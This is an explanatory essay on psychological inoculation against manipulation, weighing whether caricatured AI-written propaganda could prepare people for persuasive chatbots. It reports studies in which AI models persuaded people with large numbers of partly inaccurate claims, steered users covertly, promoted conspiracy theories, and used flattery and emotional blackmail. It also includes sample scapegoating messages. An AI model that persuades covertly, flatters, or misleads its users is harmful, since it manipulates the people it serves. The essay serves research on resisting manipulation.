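# Caricatured AI Propaganda as Inoculation Against Manipulation

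## What is psychological inoculation, and what would a caricatured AI dose add?

Psychological inoculation builds resistance to persuasion by showing people a weakened example of it in advance, along with a warning and a refutation. The name comes from vaccination, which uses a harmless form of a virus to prepare the body for the real one. The American social psychologist William McGuire developed the theory around 1960. In the past decade, psychologists have applied it to online misinformation and manipulation, usually under the name prebunking, a broader term that also covers other kinds of advance warning. The dose is the example of manipulation that people see during the procedure.

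Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write propaganda in almost any style on request, and they can also persuade people in conversation. This makes them both a new source of doses for inoculation and a new source of manipulation to resist. One approach is to have a model write manipulation so exaggerated that hardly anyone could believe it and explain to people how it works, in the hope that they will then better resist a model that argues well. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what a dose does to the person who receives it, which McGuire spent several years trying to find out.

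### Toothbrushes and truisms

At the end of the Korean War, 21 American prisoners chose to move to communist China instead of going home, and many Americans blamed brainwashing. The remedy experts favoured was teaching young people more about American ideals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *You Won't Believe This* (2024). McGuire thought instead that the prisoners gave way because they had never met the other side's arguments, like someone who grows up in an "aseptic" environment and falls ill at the first serious infection.

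To study this in a laboratory, McGuire used cultural truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone in a society holds and hardly anyone hears challenged. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) used four that his students took for granted: that people should brush their teeth after every meal, have a chest X-ray every year and see a doctor every year, and that penicillin had been a great benefit to mankind. He reasoned that people defend their beliefs mostly by avoiding counterarguments, which keeps them confident but leaves them with no practice at answering objections and no sense that they might need it.

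The 168 students in this experiment believed they were trying out a test of analytical ability for selecting government officials. In a single two-hour session, they read messages of about 600 words and underlined the main clause of each paragraph. Some messages were attacks, which presented two counterarguments to a truism with apparent factual support. Others were defences, either supportive or refutational. A supportive defence gave two arguments for the belief. A refutational defence presented two objections as ones people occasionally raise and answered each in detail. For the truism that people should see a doctor every year, one pair of objections was that annual visits would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation.

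McGuire had written two pairs of objections for every belief, so he could attack students either with the objections they had just seen answered or with a fresh pair. Researchers call the defence refutational-same when the attack repeats the answered objections, and refutational-different when it brings new ones. Among the students who read their defence before the attack, beliefs came out like this:

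| What the students read, in order | Mean belief (15 = full agreement) |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutation, then attack with the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then attack with new objections | 9.96 |

The attack lowered undefended beliefs by two and a half points. Refuting the same objections in advance prevented nearly all of that loss. Supportive arguments prevented little of it, although students who read them and met no attack had the strongest beliefs of any group, at 13.48. Vinson (1978) reviews the whole series of experiments in *Resistance to Persuasion* and reports that McGuire called this pattern the "paper tiger" effect.

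In the bottom row, refutation gave no protection against new objections, which is a problem for anyone hoping that a dose will protect against more than itself. McGuire thought that seeing one objection answered unsettles people enough to make them look for their own reasons, but that people who have never had to defend toothbrushing need time to find any. Here the attack came within minutes. Other experiments in the series fit this explanation. With a two-day gap, an attack lowered undefended beliefs from 12.62 to 6.64. Students with supportive essays ended at 7.39, and students with refutations of the same objections at about 10.3. Vinson reports that with a week's gap, even students who had read refutations of different objections ended at 8.70, against 5.73 for students with no defence, and did about as well as the refutational-same group. When McGuire supplied supportive arguments along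 with the refutation, belief held at 11.25 against new objections even within the single session.

The basic result has held up. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first of McGuire's inoculation experiments with 679 students in the Netherlands, leaving two to seven days before the attack. Inoculated students lost 1.40 points of belief, compared with 2.40 for students given supportive essays and 2.22 for students given no defence. On one of the two beliefs, the value of antibiotics, inoculation did not reliably beat having no defence. The team also had trouble finding truisms. In their pilot, none of McGuire's original beliefs reached an average of 13. Vinson had the same problem in 1978, when only 20 of 80 answers about toothbrushing were at the top of the scale, compared with up to three quarters of answers from McGuire's students.

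McGuire warned that his findings might not carry over to beliefs that people know to be controversial. Someone who already expects an argument has a reason to take supportive material seriously. Vinson describes later experiments by Pryor and Steinfatt in which supportive essays protected strong beliefs that were no longer unquestioned just as well as refutations did. So showing people the opposing case has the clearest advantage for beliefs they have never heard attacked, and political beliefs are rarely like that.

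### How a dose is thought to work

McGuire's theory describes a series of steps, some better supported by evidence than others. The first is usually a forewarning, a notice that someone is about to try to influence you. It is meant to produce what inoculation researchers call threat, the recognition that a belief you thought safe is open to attack. Threat need not be frightening, and an unexpected objection can produce it without a forewarning. In 1962, McGuire and Papageorgis found final belief scores of 11.67 among warned students and 10.93 among unwarned students. Vinson reports that the whole difference came from students who had read supportive arguments. The others had read objections, which in effect had already warned them.

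Threat in turn motivates people, because those who feel vulnerable pay attention to the answers they are given and look for more. How much threat this takes is unclear. McGuire got more resistance from high-threat messages than from low-threat ones, but *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* reports that an earlier meta-analysis could not establish that threat changes the size of the effect. In *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, Compton and van der Linden (2026) prefer to treat threat as a threshold, meaning that a message needs enough to trigger people's defences, but adding more may not strengthen them.

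The next step is refutational preemption, which means answering an argument or exposing a trick before people meet it in a real attempt to influence them. This gives the newly motivated person material for a defense and makes the attack somewhat less credible. McGuire had students rate the credibility of the attacking arguments on a scale that ran up to 70. Students with no defense rated them 53.69, and students who had read refutations of the same arguments rated them 45.20. Refutations of different arguments lowered the rating by about as much.

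The final step is practice. After seeing an objection refuted, people should get better at raising and answering objections themselves, which researchers call counterarguing. McGuire's evidence for this was weak. Students who had read refutations thought of somewhat more arguments than other students, but the difference was not statistically reliable. More recent accounts attribute more of the protection to memory of the lesson.

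The dose must therefore be strong enough to provoke a defence but too weak to persuade. McGuire wrote of counterarguments in a weakened form that "stimulates—without overcoming" a person's defences. Sander van der Linden, the Cambridge psychologist who has done most to promote prebunking, and his colleague Jon Roozenbeek, quoted by the Pulitzer Center, want a dose to "raise eyebrows" without convincing anyone. People given too weak a dose feel no threat and think the refutation belabours the obvious, while too strong a dose persuades them of the propaganda.

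McGuire weakened his doses of opposing argument by refuting them. For example, the worry that annual check-ups would swamp the clinics is serious, and only the answer that followed made it harmless. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* gives the same account of modern prebunks, in which the advance refutation weakens the misinformation. A caricature instead makes the example itself weak, before anyone refutes it.

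### Claims, tricks and who does the work

Present-day prebunking has also changed what it teaches. McGuire used issue-based inoculation, which rebuts particular claims on one subject. Technique-based inoculation teaches people how a method of manipulation works, such as scapegoating or the false dichotomy (two choices presented as the only ones), in the hope that they will recognise it on any subject. Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), in *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation*, a handbook for campaigners, expect issue-based work to protect more strongly on its own topic and technique-based work to protect across more topics. Fransen and colleagues doubt that the two are the same process. McGuire's students were strengthening a belief they already held, whereas someone who learns to spot scapegoating may have no belief at stake. That person might also recognise a message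 as misleading and still be persuaded by it, which is a serious objection when the persuader is a capable chatbot.

Inoculation can be passive or active. In the passive form, people read or watch a refutation. In the active form, they produce something themselves, such as counterarguments in some of McGuire's experiments or fake news in the browser game *Bad News*. Harjani and colleagues advise that more involvement brings larger and longer effects, but the passive form did better in an early comparison by McGuire. After an attack that used the same objections, students who had read refutations ended at around 11.3, and students who had to write their own ended at around 9.3. McGuire's explanation was that the writers lacked good material. Unpractised people may be unable to refute a clever argument, and people asked to take apart propaganda without help could have the same problem.

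### What counts as a caricature

A caricatured dose is an example of manipulation, deliberately exaggerated so that its manipulative features are easy to see and hard to believe. Like any dose, it comes with a forewarning and a refutation that names the trick. In a caricatured AI dose, a language model writes the example, which might be a leaflet, a fake news story or a series of chatbot messages.

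A caricature has very little power to persuade, but it makes the manipulation easy to see. It differs from a merely weak argument, such as "The plan is bad because it will cost a little money", which contains no manipulation to learn from. A realistic example, one that could circulate as it stands, keeps its full power to persuade, so any weakening has to come from the warning and the refutation.

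Satire is harder to distinguish from a caricatured dose because it also exaggerates, but satirists have their own point to make and rarely explain the technique. Satire can therefore protect people from persuasion or be used to persuade them. Compton and van der Linden describe one study in which watching a political parody made people less receptive to a later campaign advertisement, and another in which researchers inoculated people against parody videos that corporate front groups had made to shift opinion on internet policy.

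People also come across crude AI propaganda on their own. It may be word for word identical to a caricatured dose, but no one warns them beforehand that manipulation is coming or explains afterwards how it worked. Some will believe it, while others will laugh and may conclude that AI propaganda is always this crude.

### One message in three versions

Suppose the council of Marrowby, an invented town, is about to vote on closing Ferry Road to cars on Saturdays. Three shops on the road have shut in the past year because the landlord raised the rents. The cycling club pushed hardest for the plan, and few of its members shop there. The traders' association also supports it. An opponent of the plan decides to scapegoat the cyclists, that is, to blame them for a problem they did not cause.

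As a caricature, the message might run:

> WAKE UP, MARROWBY!!! Who shut our shops? THE CYCLING CLUB! Who made it rain on the summer fair? THE CYCLING CLUB! They are coming for your kettle next. You have ONE HOUR to stop them!

As a realistic specimen:

> Three shops have gone from Ferry Road in a year, and the cycling club still wants it shut to cars. They ride through, but we have to live here. If you care about this town, tell the council no before Thursday.

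And as the subtle version, of the sort a fluent chatbot could fit to one resident who has said she likes the idea:

> Quieter Saturdays would be a real gain. I'd just like to know how the plan fits with what has been happening on Ferry Road. Three shops have closed there, and few members of the group that pushed hardest for the change use the street. Does that group seem to be weighing the whole town's interests?

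| Cue | Caricature | Realistic specimen | Subtle version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Open, and for absurd things | Hinted at by putting two facts side by side | Left for the reader to infer |
| Emotion | Capitals and alarm | Resentment in ordinary words | Warmth towards the reader |
| Facts | Mostly impossible | True, with a false connection | True, with the rents and the traders missing |
| Pressure | One hour | A deadline and an appeal to loyalty | None |
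| Aim | Obvious | Obvious | Hidden behind a question |

The third version lacks almost everything that makes the caricature easy to spot. Nothing in it is false, and it contains a concession that a fair-minded person might make. But all three versions blame a group without evidence that it caused the harm. A refutation could therefore teach different lessons, depending on which features it explains. If it focuses on the capital letters and the one-hour deadline, it prepares readers only to spot those features. If it explains that scapegoating works by attaching a real grievance to a convenient culprit, and tells readers to ask what connects the two, it at least gives them a question that would expose the third version. Answering that question would still take some effort, because the resident would have to find out about the rents.

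### For and against exaggeration

A caricatured dose stays well below the upper limit. Nobody is likely to finish the first message believing that cyclists control the weather, and anyone who copied it and posted it elsewhere would probably do little harm. Compton and van der Linden compare humour to an adjuvant, the additive that strengthens the body's response to a vaccine, and suggest that it could make a lesson more memorable and people less defensive. Inoculation researchers already use humour. In one climate study, they weakened a petition's claim that thousands of scientists reject global warming by pointing to signatories such as Charles Darwin and a member of the Spice Girls. But nobody has measured how much the joke contributes, and Compton and van der Linden say the same about humour across the whole field. Caricatures are also cheap to produce, because a language model can write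 a new one for every town, technique and week's news in seconds, work that once took scriptwriters and game designers.

The central doubt is that caricature may teach cues that capable persuaders do not use. In McGuire's terms, a caricatured dose followed by a subtle chatbot looks much like the refutational-different condition, which gave no protection when the attack came at once and considerable protection after a week, so his results can support either side. A study that Compton and van der Linden describe is more worrying. Warning people how sarcasm persuades removed the advantage sarcastic messages otherwise had, but because the warning had prepared them for sarcasm, they were less able to resist a message in plain, literal prose.

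A caricature can also be too weak a dose. A ridiculous example can lead readers to think that only a fool would fall for it, so they feel no threat. They are then much like McGuire's students with their supportive essays, pleased with their beliefs but unprepared to defend them. A forewarning might fix this, as it did for those students, if it makes clear that real manipulation will look nothing like the example.

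Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, emphasises threat more than most. He teaches courses on using AI and argues that people need guided exposure to AI failures because instruction alone will not protect them. He considers telling students that chatbots make things up only a supportive defence, and argues that resistance comes from having been fooled. He proposes a cycle that runs from enthusiasm, through disillusionment, to a calibrated trust that varies with the task. One of his students let an AI system design a whole application, watched it fail in a live demonstration and called the experience "humiliating". The student later took over the design and testing, and left the AI to write single functions. If Komissarov is right that people must be fooled to become resistant, a caricature has a problem, because it never fools anyone.

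He acknowledges that the idea is "empirically untested in the AI domain". His main course had 57 students and no control group, he used no validated measure of trust before and after, and he made his observations informally while knowing what the theory predicted. His subject also differs somewhat from propaganda, since he deals with flattery and false confidence from systems that are not trying to manipulate anyone. *Immunizing with information*, a 2021 paper, had already applied inoculation messages to chatbots' response failures.

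Komissarov calls for a trial that would randomly assign people to guided exposure, plain instruction or no intervention, observe how they actually use AI after a delay, and test whether protection against one kind of distortion carries over to another. To test caricature, researchers would also need a group trained on realistic examples, and would need to expose everyone to a persuasive model at the end. Nobody appears to have run that experiment.

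## How does AI persuasion work when it succeeds?

Such an experiment would need to end by exposing participants to a capable persuader. Researchers have observed language models arguing with tens of thousands of people. The most persuasive models mostly just gave people many facts in conversations of about ten minutes.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed an issue with a language model, and then rated their agreement again. The team used 19 models and 707 issues, told each model which side to argue, and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after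 two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

Some participants talked to the model, while others read a 200-word message from it. Conversation moved opinion 41% further than the message did with GPT-4o, and 52% further with the larger GPT-4.5.

Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive. The team estimated that ten times as much training computation adds about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different post-training differed by 3.5 points. The team also trained for persuasion directly, using a reward model, a second model that had learned from past conversations to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would shift a person furthest. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching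 one version of the far larger GPT-4o. Post-training increased persuasive power by as much as 51%, and a better prompt (the written instructions a model receives) increased it by as much as 27%.

The most persuasive prompt told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (recasting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (relying on sympathetic listening and personal stories) both did worse than the simple instruction, despite their good reputation among campaigners. Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, politics and stated reasons, added only 0.4 points on average.

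The team then counted the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were broadly accurate. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share fell from 78% to 62%. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they started out opposed. In those conditions the models made about 22 claims per conversation instead of the usual 5 or 6, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

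The falsehoods look more like a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it. When one model was told to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Even under the most persuasive conditions, about 70% of the claims were accurate, so someone who had learned only to spot lies would be unprepared for most of what such a chatbot told them.

### Against people who persuade for a living

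In June 2026, several of the same researchers released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), which compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the policy questions, had paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

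| Human persuaders | Opinion shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their own conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they fit in about 50% more claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual debater, canvasser or online worker reliably beat the AI.

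The AI's persuasive advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace. The models normally replied at once, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned dropped by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was.

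People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

The model's advantage over the canvassers extended to donations. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. The model had instructions to explain concretely what donations achieve. Compared with a chat about something else, the model raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

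An earlier experiment on immigration shows that a conversation with a chatbot can affect people's attitudes for weeks. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that US state colleges charge residents. Some of the 5,198 participants watched an unrelated video instead. On a five-point scale of support for immigrants' benefits, people who had just talked to the chatbot were 0.363 points more supportive than those who had watched that video. Among those who returned five weeks later, the difference was 0.206 points. A three-minute video of a teacher talking about his students had about the same effect as the chatbot both times. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as a human or an AI.

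That chatbot ran on a 2024 model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested 2025 models on the same question. Conversations raised support by about 20 percentage points, clearly more than the increase of about 13.5 points from a campaign video of under a minute.

### How much of it is the facts?

The two studies by Hackenburg's teams suggest that AI persuades through the quantity of information it provides. Chen, Kalla and Le found mixed results when they used the 2025 study's fact-heavy prompt. It slightly increased the effect of Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok but nearly halved that of OpenAI's GPT-5, from about 20 percentage points to 11. Averaged over all models, it gave no advantage.

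A model scored 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Citing named sources and numbers did not correlate with how much people's views shifted. Affirming the person's concerns and responding to what they said were associated with larger shifts, and openly rebutting them with smaller ones. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone a state representative, had the strongest association with larger shifts. These are correlations, however, and the persuading model may well suggest a phone call because the person has already been persuaded.

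More direct evidence comes from experiments that bar chatbots from using facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) studies chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories. A chatbot that was not told to persuade, but could offer relevant facts and counterarguments, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard persuasive version. The effect shrank sharply when the researchers barred the chatbot from using evidence or reasoned argument. Chen, Kalla and Le object that banning facts in such experiments may make a model worse at everything. The experiment with slowed-down models avoids that objection because those models could use any facts, but slowing them also made them write fewer words, so it cannot separate the effect of facts from the effect of length.

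AI persuasion seems to work largely through facts, or claims that sound like facts, whether or not they are true. An attentive manner probably helps too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the chatbot that misled them as more informative and more collaborative than the one that corrected them.

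### Open argument and covert steering

In nearly all these experiments, people discussed one issue with a partner who argued for one side. But a common fear is that an everyday assistant could nudge its users over months without their noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

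Eight weeks of covert steering moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, so the gap reflects its few opportunities to argue as well as any weakness in covert argument. An assistant would face the same limit in everyday use. Everyday use seems even less persuasive when the model isn't steered. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models instructed to argue a side moved people towards it, while informational chats without such instructions had no detectable effect.

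So open conversation is a much stronger attack today, and inoculation should prepare people for it first. But attackers have trouble getting people to take part. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people into a persuasive conversation. Chen and colleagues made a similar point in 2025. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning, but judged conventional campaigns much easier to expand.

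Several commentators have looked for effects outside the laboratory and found little. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, the results should be visible by now. Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, but stresses that persuasive ability is hard to measure. The lack of visible effects should therefore be interpreted with caution, since a successful campaign might not be easy to see from outside.

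A method that teaches people to spot manipulation also fits awkwardly with conversations in which an AI argues openly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, a chatbot that openly argues for a higher minimum wage is not manipulating anyone unless its figures are false or chosen to mislead. Someone trained to look for a hidden purpose may find none, because the chatbot stated its purpose at the start.

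### Articles, fakes and slop

AI-written propaganda can persuade people who only read it and never talk with the AI. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns, likely Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3, an early language model, write new ones on the same themes. They tested both sets on 8,221 Americans in December 2021. Among respondents who read nothing, 24.4% agreed with the articles' main claims, such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's versions. When a person improved the prompts and picked the best output on each theme, agreement reached 52.7%.

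These shifts look larger than most of the chatbot results, but the two are not comparable. Goldstein told Stanford HAI in *The Disinformation Machine* (2024) that people know little about such foreign policy questions and have seldom made up their minds about them, so he would expect smaller effects on something like the choice of a candidate.

Real propagandists have mostly used AI to produce more content. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site copied articles from partisan outlets almost word for word until September 2023, when its operators began using GPT-3 to rewrite them. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier peak and the range of subjects widened, while survey respondents found the articles as persuasive as before. Some articles were published with the model's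 notes still attached, including one explaining that the text "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government". Even so, a false story from the site about Ukraine's president buying yachts spread to tens of thousands of social media accounts, including those of members of Congress.

In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) coined the title word for unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They expect it to work through repetition, since people tend to find a statement truer the more often they meet it, and through alarm, since threats and conspiracies grab attention in a crowded feed. Neither requires an argument. Their case is theoretical, and they ask for more research on how repetition at this scale would combine with other influences. They also expect tailoring messages to individuals to help a good deal, but it added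 very little in the 2025 chatbot experiments.

A third kind of content fakes an event. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) catalogues 112 cases, of which 58 misrepresented the actions or views of prominent politicians, mostly through invented video or audio. Inoculation against this kind of content needs to teach people to check whether the event happened.

### What a caricature teaches and what a persuasive model does

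A caricatured dose, with its outrage and absurd blame, most resembles slopaganda and is very different from the chatbots that persuaded people most.

| What a caricature teaches people to notice | What the successful models did |
|---|---|
| Outrage, capital letters, alarm | Used fewer intensifying words than human persuaders, and affirmed people's concerns |
| A scapegoat | Argued about a policy and offered reasons for one side of it |
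| Absurd claims | Made dozens of checkable claims, most of them plausible and many of them true |
| A one-way message | Replied to what the person had just written |
| A false deadline | Sometimes proposed a next step, such as a phone call or a petition |

Selective use of evidence is the hardest of these to measure. A model told to argue one side will naturally present the facts that support that side, but the fact-checkers in these studies scored the claims that models made, so their scores didn't reflect what the models left out.

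Tests of manipulation show a similar gap. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios each, with another model playing the user, and scored the conversations for 15 manipulative strategies. Flattering feedback was among the most common. False urgency and emotional blackmail were rare, and flat denial of facts never occurred in the 13,000 conversations. But when emotional blackmail did appear, it had the strongest link with the simulated user giving in, so the crude cues may still be worth teaching. Real people might respond differently.

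The subtle message about Ferry Road in Marrowby was short and hid its aim behind a question. A chatbot built on these findings would more likely tell the resident outright that it opposed the closure. It would agree that quieter Saturdays sound pleasant, then bring up shop sales on closed streets in other towns, bus delays, parking revenue and delivery times, and answer each of her doubts with several more figures. At the pace of the 2026 experiments, she would get a new claim about every 23 seconds for 14 minutes. None of the claims would need to mention the cyclists, and all of them could be true even as the chatbot left out the towns where trade improved.

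## Have prebunks built on exaggerated examples worked?

Much of modern prebunking already relies on exaggerated examples, though these were written by people rather than language models. The best-known prebunking game and some of the most widely shown prebunking videos teach with jokes, cartoons and absurd headlines. Psychologists have tested them on tens of thousands of people, and these trials are the closest available evidence on whether caricature works.

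The record looks better or worse depending on what each team measured. Some asked people to name the trick in a headline, and others asked how reliable a post seemed. A few, like McGuire, tested whether people kept a belief after reading propaganda against it. The difference matters because a parent can recognise the fearmongering in a headline about baby formula and still change brands.

### Playing the propagandist

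In the free browser game *Bad News*, the player builds a fake news empire in about 15 minutes. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, describe the design, which they developed with the Dutch media platform DROG. Two meters on the screen show the player's followers and credibility. Choosing what a real propagandist would choose raises them, and choosing what a careful journalist would do lowers them. A player whose credibility falls to zero loses. Along the way the player earns a badge for each of six techniques:

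- impersonation, or posing as a real person or organisation, for instance with a slightly altered username
- emotion, or playing on fear, anger or empathy to get attention
- polarisation, or widening the tensions that already exist between groups
- conspiracy, or explaining events by the hidden control of a small and malicious elite
- discrediting, or answering criticism by attacking the critic
- trolling, or baiting people into an angry reaction

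The game's examples are deliberate caricatures. In *Prebunking interventions based on “inoculation” theory can reduce susceptibility to misinformation*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Nygren (2020) explain that they weakened the dose of misinformation with fictional examples, humour and "extreme exaggeration so that the basic point is still preserved".

The scoring, however, rewards propaganda that followers might believe, even though the examples are exaggerated. Players who lie too blatantly or pick an openly ridiculous option lose credibility or are sent down a different path. Caricatured leaflets would have no such rule, and none of the early evaluations separates the effect of exaggeration from the effects of role-play and scoring.

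In the game's first evaluation, players could rate the reliability of several tweets from 1 to 7 before and after playing, and about 14,000 people did both in early 2018. Ratings fell from 3.00 to 2.30 for a fake HBO account's announcement that a pay dispute would delay *Game of Thrones*. They fell from 2.47 to 1.97 for a claim that rich bankers were manipulating the price of Bitcoin, and from 2.37 to 1.92 for an attack on the honesty of the mainstream media. Ratings of two true tweets, about Brexit and Donald Trump's border wall, changed by no more than 0.05.

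These results are weak evidence on their own. Roozenbeek and van der Linden had no control group because they thought it wrong to turn visitors away from an educational game, so ratings may have fallen because people saw the same tweets twice or guessed what the researchers hoped for. Most players had doubted the fake tweets from the start. The true tweets reported some of the best-known news of the time, which players could recognise without judging whether the tweets were reliable. Players who had trusted the fake tweets most changed their ratings by 1.06 points, against 0.19 for the rest, and the researchers took this as a sign that the game helps the most vulnerable. But people who give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones when asked again, whatever they did in between.

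The drops were similar in translated versions of the game. Average ratings of fake posts fell from 2.59 to 2.13 among German players, from 2.36 to 1.99 among Greek players and from 2.52 to 2.14 among Polish players. The pattern is therefore not limited to English speakers, but its cause remains uncertain because these studies also relied on volunteers and had no control group.

*Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reports the first randomised test. About 200 people played either *Bad News* or *Tetris* for 15 minutes and rated the reliability of 18 invented posts before and after. Ratings fell by 0.45 points in the *Bad News* group and by 0.09 in the *Tetris* group. The posts did not appear in the game, and the researchers had written them to look realistic, so the effect carried over from the game's exaggerated examples to more ordinary ones. *Bad News*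 players also became more confident in their judgements, but only if their ratings had fallen.

However, all 18 posts were fake, so someone who left the game doubting everything would have scored as well as someone who had learned to tell good posts from bad. Later reanalyses have raised the same problem. One of them, *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025), found no evidence that the game helps people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones.

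### Ninety seconds of cartoon

The next prebunks were short animated videos, and their tests included harmless posts as well as manipulative ones. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five videos of about 90 seconds. Each one teaches a manipulation technique with the usual warning and refutation, using a joke as the weakened example. The incoherence video takes its example from the cartoon *Family Guy*, and the false dichotomy video borrows from *Star Wars*. The team chose fictional, nonpolitical examples so that no viewer would feel accused.

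In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either one of these videos or a neutral one of similar length. They then rated ten invented social media posts, each shown at random in a manipulative or a neutral version. The table gives the improvement in the gap between a person's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts, in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

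| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Deciding what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomy | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Attacking the person | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

For every video, the benefit for judging how far to trust a post was about half the benefit for recognising the manipulation technique, or less. A repeat of the emotional language experiment a year later, with 1,068 people, produced larger effects in the same order, at 0.67 for recognition, 0.44 for trust and 0.34 for sharing.

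Scapegoating, the trick in all three versions of the Ferry Road message, gave the weakest results. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that people who had not seen the video already recognised scapegoating fairly well, which left less room for the video to improve recognition. If so, a caricature of scapegoating may mostly teach people what they already know, at least when the scapegoating is as plain as it was in these posts.

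### From the laboratory to the feed

Google's Jigsaw unit then ran the emotional language and false dichotomy videos as skippable ads on YouTube. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the trial, *Experiment on YouTube reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation* (2022), reports that the ads reached about 5.4 million Americans, of whom nearly a million watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of those viewers a headline and asked which technique it contained, with four options. In total, 22,632 people answered, including a control group that had seen no video.

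An average of 18 hours after seeing the video, viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than the control group. The effect was 0.05 on a standard scale for the emotional language video and 0.13 for the false dichotomies video. The combined effect was 0.09, just short of the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. A later paper with some of the same authors describes the gain as 5% to 10%. Each substantial view cost about five cents, so even a small gain might be worth buying.

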